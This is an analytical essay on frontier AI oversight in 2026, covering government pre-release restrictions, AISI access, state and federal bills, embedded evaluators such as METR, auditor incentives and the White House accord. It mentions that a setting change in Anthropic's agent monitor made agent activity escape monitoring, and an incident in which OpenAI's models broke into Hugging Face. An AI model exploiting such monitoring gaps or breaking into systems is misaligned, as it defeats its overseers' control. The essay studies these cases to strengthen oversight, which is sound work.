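While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to give it only to approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group would have 20 partners.

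Accounts differ on whether officials could veto a customer or only comment, leaving the final decision to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The company later told Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

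OpenAI's tests had placed Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, below the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found flaws that might lead to an exploit but didn't produce a working one. The request therefore restricted a model that OpenAI, by its own standards, thought it could release with the right safeguards.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks (Cybersecurity Dive quotes the post).

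### The dispute over AISI's access

In late September, the White House asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to AISI before release. The administration wanted American officials to review them first "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that President Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models. Citing Politico, it also reported that the companies raised no objection.

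Asking AISI to wait until American officials finish could have nearly the same effect as shutting it out. If the officials used their full 30 days and a company launched its model the next day, AISI would have no time to test it first. Its findings would come too late to help the developer fix a weakness before customers could exploit it.

It is unclear how much effect the request had. Kommersant wrote that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after receiving the request. But Anthropic released that model at the start of September, more than three weeks before news of the request broke. Either officials had made the request privately much earlier, or Anthropic had another reason for limiting access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September decision as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

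The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

The dispute showed that AISI's access depended on the White House, as well as on the British government's interest in testing and the companies' willingness to allow it. No public report identifies a law that required the companies to comply with the request. But Anthropic had lost two products because of a government letter three months earlier, and both companies would need the administration's goodwill again.

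### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics say American developers now need the government's permission to release a powerful model, despite what the June order says. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were repurposing old powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

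The administration's formal answer is the order's clause against compulsory licensing. The export controls came from a separate law and applied to two named models. Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to address the security risks. A defender could add that a government that learns of a possible danger can't always wait for Congress.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence, meaning permission required by law, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In his letter, Lutnick demanded a licence and threatened penalties, and he later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the controls as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model. Strictly, though, they applied only to foreigners, so a company that could check its users' nationality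 might have kept its American customers.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. OpenAI received a request, and there is no public evidence of a legal order. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a source in its headline as saying that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI could have refused the request, but even without such a warning it had good reason to fear the consequences, because the government had taken a rival's best models offline two weeks earlier.

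The critics are therefore right about Anthropic's two models and probably mostly right about GPT-5.6. These cases don't show that every developer needed permission for every powerful model. The process also lacked much of what makes a licensing system tolerable for companies, such as published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, Gioino (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration in August how it judged a model to be a security risk, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed, all of which an applicant for an ordinary licence could look up.

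King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders to be able to impose penalties. In the United States in the summer of 2026, CAISI was informed but couldn't impose penalties, while the commerce secretary could impose them without publicly explaining what he knew.

### State laws and proposals before Congress

Some American developers also have binding duties under state law. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

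| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Could officials block a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No |
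| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Not law | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Not law | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Accept government evaluators inside the company; pay for some harm done by models | Yes |

California's law applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York will generally require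 incident reports within 72 hours, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Neither law would settle the argument over Wren. Companies have to report incidents that actually happen, so an alarming test result from CAISI would probably not count. Calder would have to publish a summary of its own risk assessment, but it could stand by its chemists' opinion. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company makes them reasonably and in good faith. Calder would risk violating that rule if its chemists had privately agreed with CAISI.

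These laws limit a company's freedom to choose what it discloses. In California, a large developer that publishes nothing about its safety framework is breaking the law. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their voluntary promises, by contrast, they had to search for evidence that the companies had kept them, and gave no point when they found none.

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. For Calder, they differ most in what happens if it and the regulator can't agree. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide to block Wren, which could be harder to justify without binding standards. Under the MONITOR Act, Wren would stay off the market until officials approved it, so a long dispute would hurt Calder more than the regulator. Requiring approval would prevent more launches of dangerous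 models, but it would also delay more safe ones when testers were mistaken or short of staff.

The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, which might have let the government learn about Wren's chemistry abilities months before launch. The draft would also let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a provision aimed more at misalignment than at misuse. If a customer deliberately used Wren to make a nerve agent, this provision might not make Calder liable. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then Calder would probably have replaced Wren with a more capable model.

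## How independent outside evaluation differs

CAISI and AISI can test a developer's model but see little of the company itself, while a few private organisations have begun to see much more. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a Californian non-profit, would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them hardware and a place to work, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic doesn't employ the six, but that alone doesn't make them independent of it.

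### Four questions about independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the work, who chooses what to examine, who controls access and who controls publication.

Suppose Calder wants an outside opinion on its next model and hires the same firm of biologists as before. The firm would like another contract after this one, so it has a reason to describe doubtful results favorably, even if nobody asks it to. Calder has asked only about pathogens, so the biologists won't learn what information the model can give about nerve agents. They need Calder's permission to see customers' logs, and Calder can end the work at any time. When they finish, Calder publishes one paragraph about their work.

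Now suppose a charity pays the biologists, who have full access and can examine anything, but Calder can still veto their report. The work will be better, but the public may be worse off. If Calder allows only favourable reports to be published, readers will see only honest, expert and reassuring ones and overestimate how safe its models are.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses what to examine | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
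|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A government body under a voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Officials, within what the developer supplies | The developer | Not disclosed for CAISI |
| A contracted evaluator | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
| An embedded assessor | Varies; METR has relied on donors | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The developer | The assessor, but the developer can redact |
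| An auditor required by law | Usually the developer | The law sets the subject | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

In every voluntary arrangement, the developer can refuse access to outside evaluators. A bank can't refuse its official examiners, because the law gives them a right to enter.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A tester with access only to the model could not have done this. The evaluator found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In one, changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it.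 According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Over roughly the same weeks, METR ran a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the dangers of misaligned agents working inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Meta took part, although in June it was still resisting government reviews. A company may find a non-profit less threatening than a government because a non-profit can't order it to act on a bad finding.

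The second embedded assessment followed the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too few people to review all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site still helped, because they could ask how OpenAI had put together the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the limits of the first one.

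The arrangement Anthropic announced in October has a broader scope than either of these. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work full-time inside a bank. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, because Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires it to let METR stay.

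In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter because a developer may replace a model within two or three months, so a warning published after ten weeks may be about a model that few people still use.

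Financial ties can complicate independence. METR said in 2025 that it took no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free use of their models. Goodfire, a company that has assessed OpenAI's models, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. That might make Goodfire harder on OpenAI than a contractor would be, but it would also give OpenAI an easy way to dismiss Goodfire's criticism.

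Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board. They think the worst problems should eventually be reported to a government body. They also mention that exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, might reassure nervous developers. Such a clause would let a company block publication, which it would most want to do after a bad result.

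These assessments mostly concern misalignment and companies' internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

### What METR added to Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report more than once, with different amounts of access. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

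Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It put less weight on the safeguards and on how Anthropic had trained the models.

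This disagreement matters because a conclusion that depends on good safeguards may hold for the next model, but one that depends on limited ability weakens whenever the company releases a more capable model, as Anthropic did in November. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

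METR improved the argument without running any tests. But Jurkovic and colleagues could judge only what Anthropic had written down, so they would probably have missed any problem the company had overlooked.

For its next review, METR had the private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. The review covered automated research, the danger that AI will speed up AI development faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

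However, readers learned less about the evidence this time. According to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

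In October, Anthropic had a veto and redacted nothing, but METR had seen little. METR had seen a great deal by the November review, but its readers had to take much of it on trust. Because METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, readers at least knew to be careful.

Neither review covered weapons. A review of biological misuse would probably need even more redactions, and with better justification, because the evidence itself could help an attacker. The public would then depend heavily on the evaluator's reputation.

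### What outsiders do about misuse

Contractors with specific tasks do most of the outside work on misuse. For example, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1, and Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's early uplift trial. The developer hired them and described their results in its own documents.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, has tested models with their safeguards removed and also writes tests for others to use. In 2025 SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and academic colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory. For example, a test-taker might see a photograph of a failed experiment and have to work out what went wrong. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, better than 94% of the expert virologists tested, even though they answered questions in their own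 specialities and had access to the internet.

Anthropic later used this test on Mythos 5.1. SecureBio could influence Anthropic's assessment without seeing the model, because it had already decided what counted as a hard question about viruses. It also kept the questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. But a developer that runs the test itself still chooses which version of the model to test, what settings to use and how to describe the score.

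Embedded assessors could look for misuse problems that no set of questions would reveal. Anthropic ran its contractors' platforms for almost a year without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. An assessor inside the company could have listed every place the model was running and checked which filters each one had. They could also check a random sample of the conversations the filters flagged to see whether staff were right to dismiss them.

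That work needs people who can recognise a dangerous answer. None of the four organisations OpenAI chose specialises in biology or chemistry, so OpenAI would need to add one that does, or its assessors would have to hire specialists.

### How outsiders can fail

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people he had lived with or dated.

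METR's reviews, published after that article, are some evidence against this view. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have called the company's risk report far from adequate. Still, METR agreed both times that the overall risk was low, which was probably the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. This doesn't show whether METR was deferential or simply right. Gyges' objection about revocable access also applies regardless of what METR concludes.

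Other failures come from lack of skill or care. The outside firm Irregular accidentally let Meta's model onto the internet while testing it. Outside evaluations can also create false confidence. In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified that a clothing factory in Karachi met an international standard for working conditions, including safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

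A single disaster can't show how often auditors are wrong, because nobody hears about the safe factories they correctly approved. Measuring their error rate takes a second, more reliable check on many of the same sites.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with such checks in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year. The auditor reported to the state regulator, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

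The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- **Random assignment:** factories could no longer choose their auditors.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever they found.
- **Re-checks:** independent technical staff went back to the factories and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
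- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had often reported readings just below the limit, regardless of actual emissions.

By those figures, a clean audit was weak evidence that a factory was within the limit. Out of 100 factories, 59 were over the limit, and auditors reported seven as over it. Even if all seven reports were correct, 52 of the other 93 factories were over the limit too. A factory with a clean audit therefore had at least a 56% chance of being over it, compared with 59% for a factory picked at random.

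Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a pollution limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

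The researchers introduced all the reforms at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The reforms may also have worked as well as they did because the regulator could punish factories, and even close them. A truthful report is less likely to change behaviour if its recipient can't act on it.

### The White House accord

The auditors that AI companies promised to hire in September will work under terms closer to Gujarat's old system. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks each company for four layers of protection, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees them all. The accord had no dates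 at first. In December the six signatories accepted these, which Stan took from a White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
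| Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check progress | 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers risks from cyber attack, biology and chemistry, so its auditors should examine subjects that the embedded assessments have mostly not covered. Mascellino doesn't list nuclear weapons among those risks. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but has not signed the accord.

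The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and the company will write those standards itself. There is also no deadline for auditors to finish their work. If Calder had signed, it could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report a year later and still meet every deadline.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these complex models. That is a fair description of the task, but the same difficulty will make weak audits hard to notice.

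Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it. The evidence from Gujarat suggests changing this arrangement first. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could pay the auditors from it. If each company contributed $5 million, the fund would have $30 million, three times CAISSI's annual budget.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had many auditing firms that could measure smoke. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to examine frontier AI developers. A lottery might send specialists in deceptive AI to assess a company's virology filters. It would be more sensible to draw from a separate list of qualified auditors for each type of risk. Some lists might have only two or three auditors, all of whom have friends at the companies.

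Re-checks would suit AI well because testers can repeat many evaluations with the same model and questions. Suppose an auditor reported five of Calder's results more favourably than they deserved. If somebody repeated a random 20% of the auditor's tests, the chance of repeating at least one of those five would be about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). An auditor who depended on their reputation might not take that risk. But this would work only for tests with a clear result. If the auditor had generously judged a filter "adequate", a second expert could disagree without proving the auditor wrong.

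A more modest improvement would be to let the board committee, which receives the auditors' reports under the accord, also hire and dismiss the auditors. Managers eager to launch a model would then have less influence over the people checking it. Publicly traded American companies already have to let independent board members choose and oversee their financial auditors. Congress introduced that rule in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor more for other services than for the audit in 2000.

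### Audits required by law

Under a voluntary system, a company that admits outside evaluators may suffer bad publicity or lawsuits because of what they find, while a rival that admits none avoids both. Charnock and colleagues see this as a reason developers might limit evaluators' access. A law requiring all developers to accept an audit can reduce the problem.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Every year, they must also hire a third party to independently audit whether they have complied with that part of the law. The audit can catch a company that skipped tests it had promised or ran them late.

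An annual audit may not show whether the developer's promises were adequate. If Calder's framework calls for a two-day test of biological knowledge and Calder runs one, it could pass the audit even if two days are far too few. The audit could also be out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so an annual auditor might be examining decisions about a model that two others had already replaced. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

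The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they are obeying the AI Act, focuses more on the models themselves. Its signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for a suitable evaluator in good time and failed to find one. The second exemption is realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company might use it to avoid outside testing by offering evaluators poor terms.

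Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

In both cases the developer selects the evaluator. But the Commission can demand a company's documents and test a model itself, so it could do re-checks like Gujarat's. Evaluators who knew the Commission might repeat their work would have good reason to do it properly.

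### The case for state testers

A government body avoids some of these problems. CAISI receives no fee from the developers it tests, so it loses no income if it offends one. Officials can also use classified knowledge, as the NNSA did when it helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. They have secure buildings and computers for work that a non-profit in a shared office could not do safely. If they find something urgent, they can warn the people responsible for hospitals or power stations without first negotiating over confidentiality.

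These are strong arguments for having state testers as well as private ones, particularly for nuclear weapons and attacks on government networks. But they show only that a state tester can be independent of developers. It also has to be independent of politicians, who may want a particular result.

### Is CAISSI independent?

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that staff of CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicise the centre's decisions or soften its findings to please the industry, according to the AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

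The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST filled in temporarily. The centre also stopped publishing its research.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, whose department officially runs CAISSI, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months earlier, so the White House had gained influence over the centre with the department's consent.

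None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result. The White House also has ordinary reasons to want to hear from its testers, since somebody has to decide what to do about a dangerous model. But the administration wants American models to beat Chinese ones, which is a reason to play down a danger in an American model, and it has fought with Anthropic, which is a reason to exaggerate a danger in one of Anthropic's. A director who can lose the job in four days has little protection against pressure in either direction.

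CAISI's silence makes its independence harder to judge. When METR disagrees with Anthropic, the public can read METR's conclusion and a list of what Anthropic made it leave out. If CAISI's testers disagreed with the White House, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak.

Other state bodies have more protection. The GAO, which ran the covert chatbot tests, works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO published its unflattering results, but its independence didn't give it access to unreleased models or a classified benchmark for judging them.

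AISI is part of a government department and has no such legal protection, but it still published its alarming results on OpenAI's two Astra models. Britain has no developer that rivals OpenAI or Anthropic, so its government may have less to lose from bad news about an American model.

State and private testers could also check each other. Private auditors could do most of the testing for the six companies that signed the accord, while CAISSI repeated a random share of the tests and published any differences in the results. An auditor would then have to worry about more than pleasing its client, and CAISSI would need far fewer staff than if it did every test itself. But CAISSI would have to start publishing again, and somebody would have to make sure the White House didn't choose which differences the public saw.
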